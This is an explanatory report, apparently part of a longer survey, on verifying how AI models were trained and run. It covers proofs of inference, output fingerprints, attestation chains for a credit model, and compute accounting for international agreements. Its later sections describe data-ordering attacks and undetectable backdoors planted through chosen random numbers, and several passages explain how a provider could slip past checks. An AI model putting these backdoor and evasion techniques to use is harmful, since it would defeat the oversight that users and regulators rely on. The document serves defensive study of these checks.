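A language model writes one token at a time, so a proof about a reply has to cover every token. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) claims to present the first system that does this efficiently. It describes zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token and zkLLM as limited to components such as softmax. Six of the ten authors work for Lagrange Labs, which sells such proofs.

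| Source | Model | Text covered | Proving time | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | LLaMA-2, 13 billion parameters | 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds, plus 986 once per model | 4 seconds |
| Qu and colleagues | GPT-2 | 32 tokens, judging by the matrix sizes | 22 seconds | 0.35 seconds |
| Gailly and colleagues | GPT-2 | Whole replies | 174 tokens per minute | 1 to 3.7 seconds |
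| Gailly and colleagues | Gemma 3 | Whole replies | 86 tokens per minute | 1 to 3.7 seconds |

At the Gemma 3 rate, a 500-token reply takes about six minutes to prove. Gailly and colleagues proved up to 1,855 tokens per minute by spreading the work over several machines.

### Rerunning the model

A verifier who has the weights can rerun the model instead of asking for a proof. The bank could do this after buying the credit model, and so could anyone who pays a company to run a language model with published weights. Rerunning a language model to check a reply is faster than generating the reply, because the verifier already has the text and can process all its tokens at once. Karvonen and colleagues put the speedup at three to five times in practice.

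The verifier has to decide how closely the two replies must match, because the same model can answer the same prompt differently. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large model answered one prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely token, and rounding differences led to 80 different replies.

Ong and colleagues have the provider save a fingerprint of the model's internal values. For every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest values from the last layer, which rounding affects least, and encodes them and their positions in 258 bytes. The verifier runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and compares the values. It rejects the reply if more than 38 of the 128 values differ in their exponent (the power of two in a floating-point number), or if the remaining digits differ too much. In tests with different processors and software, honest runs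 had at most 28 exponent mismatches, runs with a secretly altered prompt had at least 67, and runs with a different model had at least 125. Ong and colleagues therefore report no false acceptances or false rejections.

Smaller changes are harder to detect. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the method fails to detect quantization, where a provider stores numbers with fewer bits to save money. Ong and colleagues expect slight updates from fine-tuning to be much harder to detect than a switch to a different model. A provider that briefly fine-tuned a model on forbidden records might therefore be able to serve it under the old model's name without being detected.

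A fingerprint also doesn't show how the provider produced the text. The provider could write a reply by hand, run it through the right model and save a perfectly valid fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues prevent this by fixing the random seed. To pick a token, the program adds random noise to each candidate's score and takes the highest total. A verifier with the same seed gets the same noise, so it can calculate which token the model should have picked. If t̂ is that token, t the one in the reply, ℓ the model's scores, g the noise and T the temperature (a setting that controls how random the replies are), the discrepancy is

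δ = (ℓ[t̂] + T·g[t̂]) − (ℓ[t] + T·g[t])

Suppose T is 1 and the scores are 2.0 for "paid" and 1.5 for "late", with noise of 0.1 and 0.9. The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so the model should write "late". If the reply contains "paid" instead, δ is 0.3. Rounding changes the totals very little, so an honest provider picks a different token only when two totals are nearly equal, and δ stays small. If the provider could choose the seed, it could try many and keep the reply it liked best, so the seed has to come from someone else or from a rule both sides agreed on beforehand.

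More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. The test detected weights stored in 4 bits with an AUC above 0.999 after 300 tokens, and a version that compares internal values needed 2 tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect every fault tested, including a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. The temperature change was harder to detect in a larger model when the test had to allow for two types of GPU.

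Checking a model's outputs does reveal something about its training data in one setting, when those outputs become training data. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning run in which untrusted machines generated text for the model's training. Validators checked random batches of this text with TOPLOC, up to 100 times faster than the machines had produced them, and rewarded or penalised the machines' owners based on the results. The check helped to establish where that part of the training data came from, but it couldn't establish the origin of the data used to train the model before the run.

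### Comparing two samples of answers

A journalist without the weights can still collect answers from a service and compare them with answers from a trusted copy of the model. Karvonen and colleagues describe a method by Gao and colleagues, called model equality testing, that treats this as a two-sample test. It asks whether two sets of answers to the same questions could have come from the same distribution. It uses a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy:

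MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2·E[k(a, b)]

Here a and a′ are two answers from the trusted copy, b and b′ are two answers from the service, and E is an average over many pairs. The function k measures how similar two texts are, for example by counting the positions where they have the same token.

Suppose each answer is either "yes" or "no". The trusted copy outputs "yes" 70% of the time and the service 50% of the time. Two answers from the trusted copy agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, two answers from the service agree with probability 0.5, and one answer from each agree with probability 0.5. MMD² is then 0.58 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.08. If both output "yes" 70% of the time, MMD² would be 0.

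Even samples from the same model differ a little by chance. To set a threshold, the journalist can shuffle all the answers, split them into two random groups, recalculate the measure, and repeat this many times. If the original value is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, the journalist concludes that the service runs something else. This test wrongly accuses about 5% of honest services.

The test can miss differences that k doesn't capture. Suppose the trusted copy answers "red car" or "blue van" equally often, while the service answers "red van" or "blue car" equally often. The two never give the same answer, but each word appears in the same position equally often in both, so a k that counts matching positions gives an MMD² of 0. A dishonest service might also recognise the test questions and send only those to the right model. Cheating is much harder for a provider that has to prove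 that individual replies came from the right model, or generate them from a given seed. But the journalist can run the two-sample test without the provider's cooperation.

### Proving a score on texts chosen later

A developer that wants to attest to a score has to show how its model performs on a whole test. zkLLMPoT, the system by Liang and colleagues, does this in four steps:

1. The auditor chooses a measure and a range of acceptable values.
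2. The trainer fixes the architecture and publishes a commitment to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and reveals them.
4. The trainer runs the committed model on these texts and proves the result.

The standard measure is the model's loss, calculated from the probability p that it gives to each token in the text:

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the loss is 0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22 = 2.30. A lower loss means better predictions.

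The trainer has to commit to the model before it sees the texts. Otherwise it could train on them and commit to a model that predicts those few texts almost perfectly and is useless for anything else. Once it has published the commitment, it can't change the weights without the auditor noticing. This protects the auditor only if the trainer couldn't guess which texts the auditor would use. If the auditor takes them from a public benchmark, the trainer may have trained on the whole benchmark before committing. If a trainer that fails can commit to a new model and try again, the auditor needs new texts each time.

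Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. Verification takes less than half a second in each case.

These times are estimates for a single text of 512 tokens. Liang and colleagues timed selected operations on synthetic numbers, rather than complete proofs, and added up the times according to how often each model uses each operation. They estimated some of the times for nonlinear functions from measurements at other sizes. The totals also exclude the commitment to the weights, which the trainer makes once per model. Committing took 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models and would take about half an hour for 13 billion parameters at the rates they report. An auditor would probably want more than one text, and 100 texts would take 68 to 98 minutes for the smaller models if the time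 grew in proportion.

### Two trainers with the same loss

The title of the paper calls the system a proof of training. If S stands for the test texts, the trainer proves only that it knows a model M and a random string ρ that satisfy these conditions:

- C_M = Com(M; ρ)
- v = loss(M, S)
- v is in the auditor's range

In a full training proof, the lender also commits to a dataset D and proves that M = Train(D, r). Neither condition is in this list, and none of the listed conditions involves D. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't prove the training steps, and they warn in their ethics statement against taking the proof as a broader guarantee of a model's provenance. But they also compare their proving times with those of actual training proofs, which prove a different statement, and call their system more efficient "as a training-outcome certificate".

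Suppose two companies train language models on the same newspaper archive. One paid for a licence, and the other copied the archive without permission. Both commit to their models, and both models have an average loss of 2.1 per token on the auditor's texts, below the limit of 2.3. Both proofs correctly verify because both models have that loss.

The two companies could even end up with identical weights if they used the same text, program and random seed on the same hardware. The auditor then couldn't tell the models apart by testing their outputs. A proof of the training run wouldn't help either, because the licence isn't part of the text. The auditor would need evidence about how each company got its files, such as a statement signed by the publisher.

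Different datasets can also produce the same model. For example, if a lender leaves sex out of the inputs, replacing a man's record with an otherwise identical woman's record doesn't change the model. Even when the weights preserve information about the data, the auditor in this protocol sees only a loss, and many models have a loss within the permitted range.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* distinguishes computational integrity (an output came from running a stated program on a stated input) from data integrity (data came from a stated source). Proving the loss establishes computational integrity for the test, but the dispute about the archive concerns data integrity. The survey adds that even a verified source may supply incorrect data.

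### When the score is what matters

Liang and colleagues argue that auditors need to know whether a released model does what its developer claims, and that loss on unseen text is the usual way to judge whether training has worked. They cite published experiments in which further training on biomedical text reduced the loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99, a difference they could easily prove with their method. They also argue that proving every step of training isn't feasible for large language models, while the time to prove a loss doesn't depend on how long training took. Sun and colleagues likewise doubt that proofs of training will ever be practical for large language models.

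Their argument works for questions about what a model can do. If the bank wants to know how well the credit model predicts defaults, it can choose test cases after the lender has committed to the model, and it hardly needs to know how the lender trained it.

Attesting a model's outputs also works for fairness that the auditor can measure. A supervisor could choose records of past borrowers and have the lender prove the difference between the model's average loss for women and for men. This may be more useful than a proof about the training data, because a model can predict worse for women even if it was trained on balanced data, or equally well for both even if 80% of the data came from men. The proof covers only the test cases and measure the supervisor chose. It also applies to a copy of the model with whole-number weights, so the supervisor would need to know how closely that copy matches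 the model in use.

The argument doesn't work for questions about the past. No score can show whether borrowers consented to the use of their records, whether a publisher licensed its archive, or whether the developer kept a certain dataset out of training. A good score also doesn't show that 45 to 55% of the lender's records describe women. Article 10(3) of the AI Act sets requirements for the data themselves, so good test results can't replace evidence about the data. A proof about the result of training doesn't answer these questions, even though proving every step may well be infeasible.

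### Does a low loss show that a record was in the data?

Liang and colleagues suggest one way to learn about the training data from a loss. The auditor chooses a single record, the trainer proves the model's loss on it, and the auditor treats a low loss as a sign that the model has memorised the record. The researchers don't report how often this inference would be wrong.

A model can have a low loss on a record that wasn't in its training data. It can predict a standard contract clause without having been trained on that particular contract, and it may have been trained only on quotations from an article. To rule this out, the auditor would have to compare the loss with that of the same model trained without the record, but that model normally doesn't exist. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of training records and 20% of other records have a loss below the auditor's limit. If half the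 records the auditor tests were in the training data, a low loss raises the probability that a given record was in it from 50% to 80%. If only 1 in 100 were, a low loss raises that probability from 1% to about 4%.

Choi and colleagues' memorisation test is more reliable because it covers many texts and several checkpoints, while this proof covers one record and only the final model.

A publisher can get much better evidence by planning ahead. Before publishing an article, it could write 1,000 versions of one sentence, each with a different random number, pick one at random to publish, and keep the others secret. Later, the trainer would prove the model's loss on all 1,000. If no version had influenced the model, the published one would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the lowest loss. If it did have the lowest loss, that would be strong evidence that the model had trained on the sentence,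 though perhaps from somebody else's copy of the article.

A record can have a high loss even if the model was trained on it. The model may have processed the record once, early in training, and kept no measurable trace of it. Requiring the trainer to commit to the weights before the auditor chooses the records doesn't solve this, because a trainer that used forbidden data already knows which records to hide. It can train the model to predict those records badly before committing to the weights.

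Larger samples of output can reveal proportions in the training data, as Huang and colleagues showed with fine-tuned models. If the developer supplied the sample, a proof of inference with a fixed seed would show that it came from the committed model and that the developer hadn't chosen which outputs to include. The developer could still have trained the model to disguise the true proportions.

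## Joining separate attestations into one claim about the whole process

An applicant who is refused a loan may want to know that the decision came from a model trained on real borrowers' records, about half of them women's. No single method described so far proves all of that. A count covers a file, a proof of training covers a run, and an output attestation covers one decision. The lender can connect them by including the hashes of each step's inputs and outputs in its attestation. The verifier then checks that one step's output is the next step's input.

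### Five links behind one refusal

Suppose a credit bureau, which collects repayment reports from many lenders, compares the lender's file of 130,000 past loans with its own records and signs the file's hash. The lender removes 30,000 incomplete or duplicate records, counts the women in the remaining 100,000, trains the model and uses it to refuse an application. The table shortens each hash to three characters.

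| Link | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Source certificate | None | Raw file a41 |
| Preprocessing | Raw file a41 | Training file 7c9 |
| Proportion | Training file 7c9 | 48.2% women |
| Training | Training file 7c9 and settings | Model e02 |
| Inference | Model e02 and application 5d8 | Refusal b16 |

The verifier checks each signature or proof and then compares the hashes, which matters even if every attestation is true. Suppose the lender counts the women in the raw file instead and finds that they make up half of it. If 25,000 of the 30,000 removed records describe women, the share drops to 40% before training starts. The count attestation would then contain the hash a41 and the training attestation would contain 7c9, so the verifier would see that they concern different files.

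Without the source certificate, the verifier still knows that the model was trained on a file of borrowers, 48.2% of them women, and that this model produced the refusal, but the lender may have invented the borrowers.

Without the preprocessing link, the bureau's certificate is still valid, but nothing connects it to the training file. The lender could have kept only women who repaid on time, or used different records altogether.

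If only the proportion is missing, the rest of the chain is still valid, because no later step depends on the count. This gap is also the easiest to close, because the lender can count the women at any time as long as it has kept the file with the hash 7c9.

Without the training link, the verifier can't connect the balanced file to model e02, which a lender with two files could have trained on the unbalanced one. Without the inference link, the verifier knows how the lender made model e02, but the refusal may have come from last year's model.

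A chain of attestations is also subject to the errors of each check in it. A cheating lender has to get only one false statement past the verifier, and it can lie where the check is weakest. An honest lender has to pass every check, so if each of five checks wrongly rejects 1% of true statements, independently of the others, the lender fails at least one of them 4.9% of the time.

### Why the path needs several proofs

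In principle, the lender could prove the whole path in a single zero-knowledge proof. Balan and colleagues, whose framework has six stages from checking the raw data to removing data from the model, advise against this. The lender would probably have to redesign the proof whenever it changed the model's architecture or the data format. It would also have to prove the training again for every decision. Garg and colleagues took 70 minutes to prove the training of a logistic regression, so repeating that proof for 1,000 applications would take about 49 days. A proof system that is efficient for training may also be inefficient for inference.

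They recommend a separate proof for each stage. At each stage, the prover takes the previous stage's outputs and commitments, checks that they match, runs the stage and commits to the new outputs. It then proves that it did all this correctly.

A training proof and an inference proof may not link together even if the prover is honest. On its own, the training proof shows that some model came out of the stated training, and the inference proof shows that some model gave the stated answer. To show that it was the same model, both proofs need the same commitment to the weights, but the two proof systems may round the weights differently. One might store the weight 0.12345 as 126 at a scale of 1,024, and the other as 8,090 at a scale of 65,536. The commitments then differ, and the lender needs an extra proof that both sets of numbers represent the same model. Balan and colleagues doubt that a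 general-purpose extra proof would be efficient, but they cite ZkAudit as evidence that designers can make the two kinds of proof compatible from the start.

They find that the biggest gap is between the raw data and the training file. To produce that file, developers select which records to keep and convert them into the form that the training program needs. Selection often involves another model, such as a classifier that removes pornographic images, so the developer would have to prove that model's output for every item. At one second per proof, a billion images would take about 32 years on one machine. Conversion can also be awkward to prove. For example, if a photographer has signed a compressed image, the proof has to include the decompression.

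Researchers had developed proofs for some basic table operations, such as filtering, sorting and joining, but Balan and colleagues knew of only one system that proved standard numerical transformations used in machine learning. The lender's case is fairly easy because it only involves removing rows from a table.

Public proofs also reveal the training procedure and the model's architecture, which many companies keep secret. Balan and colleagues suggest that a regulator could check the proofs privately and issue a certificate. The applicant would then have to trust the regulator, but few applicants would check a cryptographic proof themselves anyway.

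### How three hardware systems join the links

PAL\*M, the system by Chantasantitam and colleagues, covers much more of the process than a single training proof does, from preprocessing to the model's individual answers. A verifier can chain its attestations. It has no operation for removing someone's data from a model, and it can't establish where the raw data came from.

The experiments also don't cover every step for a single model. Chantasantitam and colleagues trained GPT-2 themselves, but they measured fine-tuning and answers on three newer models that other companies had trained. The results show that the individual attestations work, but nobody has yet combined them to trace one model's answer back to a raw corpus.

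LAMINATOR uses outside certificates for facts that a computer can't check. The verifier trusts the chip manufacturer's signing key for claims about computations, such as a count or a training run, and a certifier's key for claims about the world, such as where a dataset came from or whether it is suitable for a particular use. The prover sends both kinds of evidence together, and the verifier's software combines everything about the same model hash into one model card. The credit bureau's certificate would fit in without any change to the enclaves. Duddu and colleagues expect that zero-knowledge proofs could be added in much the same way.

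*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) records the links in the attestations themselves. Its software runs alongside a training pipeline, hashes every input and output file, and signs a record of each step with a key from a trusted execution environment. Each record also contains the hashes of the records for its inputs. This helps when the same file could have more than one history. The lender might have produced training file 7c9 from the bureau's certified file, or from an unsigned copy with a few invented loans that it later deleted. The file's hash would be the same in both cases, but the hash of the preprocessing record would differ.

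Atlas then stores the records in a transparency log, a hash tree that allows new entries but makes any change to an old one detectable. A verifier checks the signatures, compares the files with known hashes, and checks that each step ran as expected. It follows the history back as far as its own rules require.

With such a log, the lender couldn't quietly replace an embarrassing count from last year. If it trained 200 models inside the system, the verifier could see all 200 runs. But the record makes it possible to detect undeclared dependencies and deliberate omissions only for steps inside the monitored pipeline, because a run on another computer leaves no entry in the log. Spoczynski and colleagues go too far when they make this claim more generally.

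In preliminary tests, Atlas added less than 8% to training time. Both test cases started from existing models, so these chains also began partway through the process. Chantasantitam and colleagues criticise Atlas for leaving graphics processors outside the protected area. They add that hashing whole files lets a dishonest host swap records between hashing and training.

### Raw data and labels

No computation on a file can show that its records describe real people. Someone has to vouch for the records, or a device has to sign them when it creates them. Some camera manufacturers have adopted a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, under which the camera signs each picture together with details such as the time and place. The standard also lets creators state whether they consent to the use of their work in AI training. Atlas stores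 its records in the C2PA format.

Cropping a picture invalidates the camera's signature. The editing program can sign the new version, but then the verifier has to trust that program. Balan and colleagues describe zero-knowledge proofs that an edited picture came from a signed original. An early system needed 306 seconds for a 128-by-128-pixel image, and a later one was about 100 times as fast. Even verifying every step back to the camera shows only what reached the sensor, which could have been a picture on a screen.

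No sensor can directly record a missed loan payment. The credit bureau can vouch for its records, but it probably got them from lenders. If it holds only what this lender reported, its signature shows that the lender hasn't changed the data since reporting it. To detect invented borrowers, the bureau would have to compare the file with independent sources, such as bank transfers or identity registers.

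Labels cause a similar problem. Suppose the lender never recorded its borrowers' sex and uses a program to guess it from their first names. If the program labels 5% of the men as women and makes no mistakes about women, a file with 43% women is measured as 45.85% women and passes. An attestation can show that the lender ran this program on this file, but somebody has to check a sample of the labels to estimate how often the program is wrong.

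### Models and data from other developers

Most companies that use a large language model start from one that another company has trained. PAL\*M's fine-tuning attestation includes the hash of that base model, but the hash contains no information about the model's training data. If the original developer has published attestations for the same hash, the verifier can link them to the fine-tuning attestation. Otherwise, a claim about the share of women applies only to the fine-tuning data.

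Balan and colleagues report a suggestion by Garg and colleagues that developers should sign the models they release, so that someone who fine-tunes one can prove which model they started from. A signature identifies the original developer, so the verifier knows whom to ask, but it doesn't prove anything about how that developer trained the model.

A model trained on synthetic data also depends on the data used to train the generator. Suppose the lender has records of 51,800 men and only 20,000 women. It trains a generator on its older records, produces 28,200 synthetic records of women and adds them to the file. The new count, 48,200 women among 100,000 records, is correct as a count of rows. A chain that includes preprocessing would reveal that a generator contributed to the file. The verifier could then ask for an attestation to the generator's training data as well, and the chain would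 split into two branches.

The source of an artificial record is easy to lose. PAL\*M's fine-tuning experiment used Alpaca-cleaned, a public dataset of about 52,000 instructions and responses. Researchers at Stanford University had generated the original version with an OpenAI model. The attestation contains the dataset's hash, but the verifier would need other evidence to learn about the OpenAI model, and couldn't trace that model's own training data.

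If the developer generates the data itself, it can attest that a particular model produced each text, but the verifier would still need to know which texts the developer discarded. For example, if a model generates equal numbers of texts about male and female patients, filtering can still leave a very unbalanced dataset.

### Data that the model generates during training

In reinforcement learning, a reward program scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model produces these answers during the run, so nobody can certify their distribution in advance.

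In reinforcement learning, the chain of attestations has to repeat at every training step. Each step's attestation would cover the prompts, the current weights, the generated answers, their scores and the new weights, which have to match the starting weights of the next step. PAL\*M's running hash could in principle include the answers as the model produces them, but PAL\*M doesn't define an operation for reinforcement learning.

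Even with a complete record, the developer has to decide what a claim about proportions means. Suppose a medical model generates 512 consultations in each of 1,000 steps, and the share of female patients falls steadily from 50% to 30%. The average is 40%, but a claim of 45 to 55% would be true for the first quarter of the run. To make a claim useful, the developer would have to state what period it covers and whether all consultations count equally or those that changed the model most get more weight.

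The attestation also needs to cover how the reward program was made. The program may be another model, trained on people's judgements about which answers are better. If those people preferred answers about men, their preference could still affect the model being trained, even with a balanced set of prompts. An attestation that covered only the prompts would be accurate but leave out one of the main influences on the result.

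### Training on many machines

When many machines train one model, every message between them is the output of one computation and the input of another. If each machine signed an attestation for each step, a run with 1,000 machines and 100,000 steps would produce 100 million attestations. The verifier would have to check them all and match the messages between them. Signing would take each machine less than an hour over the whole run, at the 17 to 32 milliseconds per signature that Duddu and colleagues measured.

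Each machine could instead keep a running hash of its messages and sign it once at the end. If one machine's record of what it sent disagreed with another's record of what it received, someone would have to find the step where the records diverged.

In federated learning, a related case, several organisations train on their own data and share only changes to the weights. Balan and colleagues describe systems in which each participant proves that its change came from data it had committed to, and the organiser proves that it combined the changes correctly.

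The overall proportion of women depends on how the organiser combines the banks' changes to the model. Suppose two banks each have 50,000 records, with 40% women at one and 56.4% at the other. Together the share is 48.2%. If the organiser gives the first bank's changes three times as much weight, the weighted share is 44.1%, which is outside the claimed range. The attestation therefore has to include the rule for combining the changes as well as the two counts.

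### Changes after the attested run

Any change to the weights gives the model a new hash. If the lender updates its model after the attested training run, the inference attestation contains a hash that doesn't appear in the training attestation. The verifier can detect the mismatch but can't tell whether the lender compressed the model or retrained it on the unbalanced file.

The lender can reconnect the attestations by also attesting the change. Chantasantitam and colleagues did this for quantization. Quantizing a model with 8 billion parameters took 813 seconds with attestation and 774 without. The attestation links the quantized model to the original, but it doesn't show that both treat applicants the same way.

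Removing a person's data is harder because the result has to last. Balan and colleagues describe a system by Eisenhofer and colleagues that proves the original training, the removal, and the record's absence from the new dataset. The person would then have to check every later version of the model to make sure the company hadn't put the record back. The system also can't show that the company uses the new model, so it would need to be combined with output attestations.

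A system's decisions can change while the model's weights stay the same. The credit model may give only a probability of default, while a separate program refuses everybody above 20%. If the lender lowers the limit to 10%, the program refuses more people, but the model's hash doesn't change. The same can happen with a language model if the developer changes its hidden instructions or adds a filter. The last attestation in the chain therefore has to cover the whole program that produces the decision, not just the model.

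### Accounting for what the developer didn't declare

A chain shows what the lender used, but showing that nothing else shaped the model takes further evidence. The training attestation can provide some of that evidence. If a proof or quote covers the entire run, and the lender couldn't choose the starting weights, no other data can have entered the model during the run, because the program read only the listed file.

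Checks that repeat only part of a run are weaker because they will almost certainly miss a change to just a few records, as Choi and colleagues acknowledge. Even a perfect proof of one run doesn't cover earlier runs, in which the lender could have chosen its settings by experimenting on other people's records.

For the largest developers, a verifier could try to account for all the computing power that might have gone into undeclared training. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a system with three parts:

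1. The firmware on AI chips occasionally saves snapshots of the weights in memory, in a form that inspectors can retrieve later.
2. Developers keep a training transcript for each run, so that they can show which run a snapshot came from and whether it followed the rules.
3. Inspectors track the supply of chips, so that nobody can build up a large, unregistered stock.

Suppose a developer uses 10% of its chips for a hidden run, and each of those chips has saved a snapshot. If an inspector picks 29 chips at random, the chance of missing the hidden run entirely is under 5%. If the run used only 1% of the chips, the inspector would need to pick 299 for the same assurance. Once the inspector picks a chip from the hidden run, the developer has to produce a transcript for a snapshot that doesn't belong to any declared run.

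Chips sold before the scheme starts may not have suitable firmware. The proposal also deliberately leaves out consumer devices and is meant for runs that need large numbers of specialised chips. It could show that a developer hadn't secretly trained a second frontier model, but it couldn't rule out that someone had fine-tuned the declared one on a small private dataset.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to agreements between states. This working paper for the research organisation RAND separates declared uses of computing power from undeclared ones. For declared uses, inspectors check how a model and its outputs were produced and whether they have the required properties. An attestation chain could do much of this checking. For undeclared uses, inspectors have to account for all the work done in known data centres and look for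 hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

They describe six kinds of evidence, which they call layers. Three depend on technology: security features in the chips, devices that record the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Each layer should eventually be able to verify compliance on its own, so a state that defeated one would still have to defeat the others.

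Accounting for computation is difficult even with power measurements. Suppose a developer declares that its program runs at 35% of the chips' maximum speed when it actually reaches 45%. The developer could finish the declared work in 78% of the stated time and use the remaining 22% for something else. The chips would be busy throughout, so a power meter might not reveal the difference. Baker and colleagues therefore list estimating the best achievable efficiency for a given program as an open research problem.

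The researchers think that states could become confident in such checks, but that a state could probably evade the technological layers until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, though it is unclear how well they would work against a state that silences its staff. The paper has not been formally peer reviewed, and its conclusions rest on existing literature, 18 expert interviews and the researchers' own analysis rather than a working system.

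Any realistic account will leave some computing power unexplained. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, suggests accounting for more than 95% of computation, to limit how much text a developer could secretly generate for reinforcement learning. For a developer with 10,000 chips, the remaining 5% would amount to 45,000 chip-days over 90 days. Training OPEN-1B took 48 chips about four weeks, or roughly 1,350 chip-days, so that 5% would be enough for about 33 runs of the same size.

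This kind of accounting would be useless for checking the lender. Its model trains in about 80 seconds on an ordinary processor, so the lender could train 200 versions in under five hours without anyone noticing. Fixed settings and a public random seed would limit the lender's choices from then on. The bank would probably have to rely on someone who works at the lender to find out whether it had tried other datasets before then.

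## What a true attestation still leaves open

Suppose the lender has an unbroken chain of true attestations. The file describes 100,000 real borrowers, 48,200 of them women. A stated program trained the model on that file alone, and the refusal came from that model. The lender could still be wrong to conclude that women made up about half of what the model learned from, or that the model treats them fairly.

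### Records that count for more than others

The claim counts each record once, but a training program can draw some records more often than others. It can also multiply a record's effect on the model by a number called a loss weight. If wᵢ is the total weight of record i, the share of women that training used is

p_w(D) = (w₁f(x₁) + w₂f(x₂) + … + wₙf(xₙ)) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Suppose a dataset has ten records, five of women and five of men. If each woman's record has a weight of 1 and each man's has a weight of 4, the weighted share of women is 5 / (5 + 20), or 20%.

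Repeated draws are easier to detect than loss weights. PAL\*M's running hash includes a record each time the program reads it, so extra draws change the hash. A loss weight doesn't change it, because the program still reads each record once per pass. The weight is part of the program or its settings. In PAL\*M, the hardware signs only a hash of the settings, so someone has to examine the settings themselves, as well as the program.

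The lender could instead make the weighted share part of its claim. In a zero-knowledge proof, it would replace the condition on p(D) with

0.45 ≤ p_w(D) ≤ 0.55

and prove that the training program used the same weights. This adds very little work to a proof that already covers training. It would also help some honest lenders. A file with 30% women fails the plain count, but if each woman's record has a weight of 7/3 and each man's has a weight of 1, the two groups count equally in training.

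Records with equal weights can still have unequal influence. In logistic regression, a record changes the model in proportion to the model's prediction error on that record. If the model predicted a 10% chance of default and the borrower defaulted, the error is 0.9. If it predicted 90%, the error is 0.1, and a record with the same inputs changes the model only a ninth as much. A record's influence therefore depends on what the model has already learned, and can't be determined by counting the records in the file.

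### The order of the records

The order of the records matters because each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. Suppose a model has a single weight, which starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each record's target. Record A has a target of 1 and record B has a target of 0. If A comes first, the weight goes to 0.5 and then to 0.25. If B comes first, the weight stays at 0 and then goes to 0.5.

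*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) studies an adversary who controls only how a training program receives genuine, unaltered data. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, an ordinary training run reached 90.5% accuracy on new pictures. Accuracy fell to between 78% and 80% when the adversary rearranged whole batches, and to at most 31% when the adversary rearranged individual pictures. Rearranging whole batches of news articles made almost no difference. In all of these tests, the program used every record once per pass, so any count of the data would have been correct.

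A bank would soon notice if its model became useless, but it would be less likely to notice a backdoor, which has no effect until its trigger appears. Shumailov and colleagues implanted a backdoor using only genuine records with correct labels. The trigger worked 91% of the time on average when the adversary could inspect the model during training and 68% when the adversary couldn't, though both figures varied widely. The usual method, which alters the data, reached 99%. The experiments used image-recognition networks, so the figures may not apply to a credit model or a large language model.

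Even an innocent change in the order of the training data can affect fairness. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained a small network 50 times to predict people's income, with the same data and starting weights but a different random order each time. They measured fairness by average odds, the average of the gaps between men and women in true-positive rate and false-positive rate. Average odds varied widely between runs, while overall performance varied much less. When they fixed the order and varied the starting weights instead, most of the variation in fairness disappeared.

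They also found that the most recent updates had the greatest effect. Fairness kept changing from one pass to the next long after overall performance had settled, and arranging the data in a particular order for a single pass was enough to control the model's accuracy for each group. This worked even when the program included a method for reducing bias. A lender could therefore train on a balanced file, choose an order or stopping point that produced the model it wanted, and truthfully attest to all of it.

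### Random numbers that the prover chooses

Starting weights had little effect in the fairness experiments, but nobody had tampered with them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan model. The company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The model performs normally in tests, but anyone with a secret key can reverse the decision on any application by changing it slightly.

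Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this is possible for two simple kinds of model, one of which is a neural network with a single hidden layer. If certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient program can distinguish the tampered model from an honest one, even with access to the weights, the training data and the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the same can be done with other popular training algorithms.

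A proof that M = Train(D, r) would be valid for such a model, because r is one of the inputs and the company chose it. The statistical test on starting weights that Jia and colleagues use in proof-of-learning wouldn't catch the tampering either, since the tampered numbers look random to any efficient test. Goldwasser and colleagues' second construction can add a backdoor to any model, but it changes the finished model, so a proof of training would expose it if the bank had approved the training program.

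Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to deal with the random numbers used in training. The verifier can supply them, the trainer can prove that it drew them correctly, or several servers can generate them together, which works as long as at least one server is honest. These remedies suit a standard training algorithm, but the researchers consider the problem much harder when the trainer also contributes expertise, since it then influences the algorithm too.

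For the lender's claim, the inputs other than the data could be fixed as follows:

| Input | Who fixes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Program, architecture, settings and record weights | The lender, in a form the verifier can read | Before the random numbers are known |
| Number of passes and the rule for choosing the final model | The lender, in the same form | Before the random numbers are known |
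| Starting weights, data order and other random numbers | A public source, or several parties together | After the lender has committed to its data and program |

The bank could supply the random numbers, but a refused applicant might suspect that the bank and the lender had chosen them together. A public source, such as the one in ZkAudit, avoids this problem. Choi and colleagues' seed rule is weaker because the lender can still try many seeds. Fairness varies enough with order that a few dozen attempts could give the lender a real choice among models.

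If nobody can control the random numbers, a bank can try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse adding random noise to every input, so that a slight change to the input no longer reverses the decision. But this works only if the change is limited in size, and a trainer who knows about the noise can prepare a backdoor that needs a larger change.

### A few hundred documents among millions

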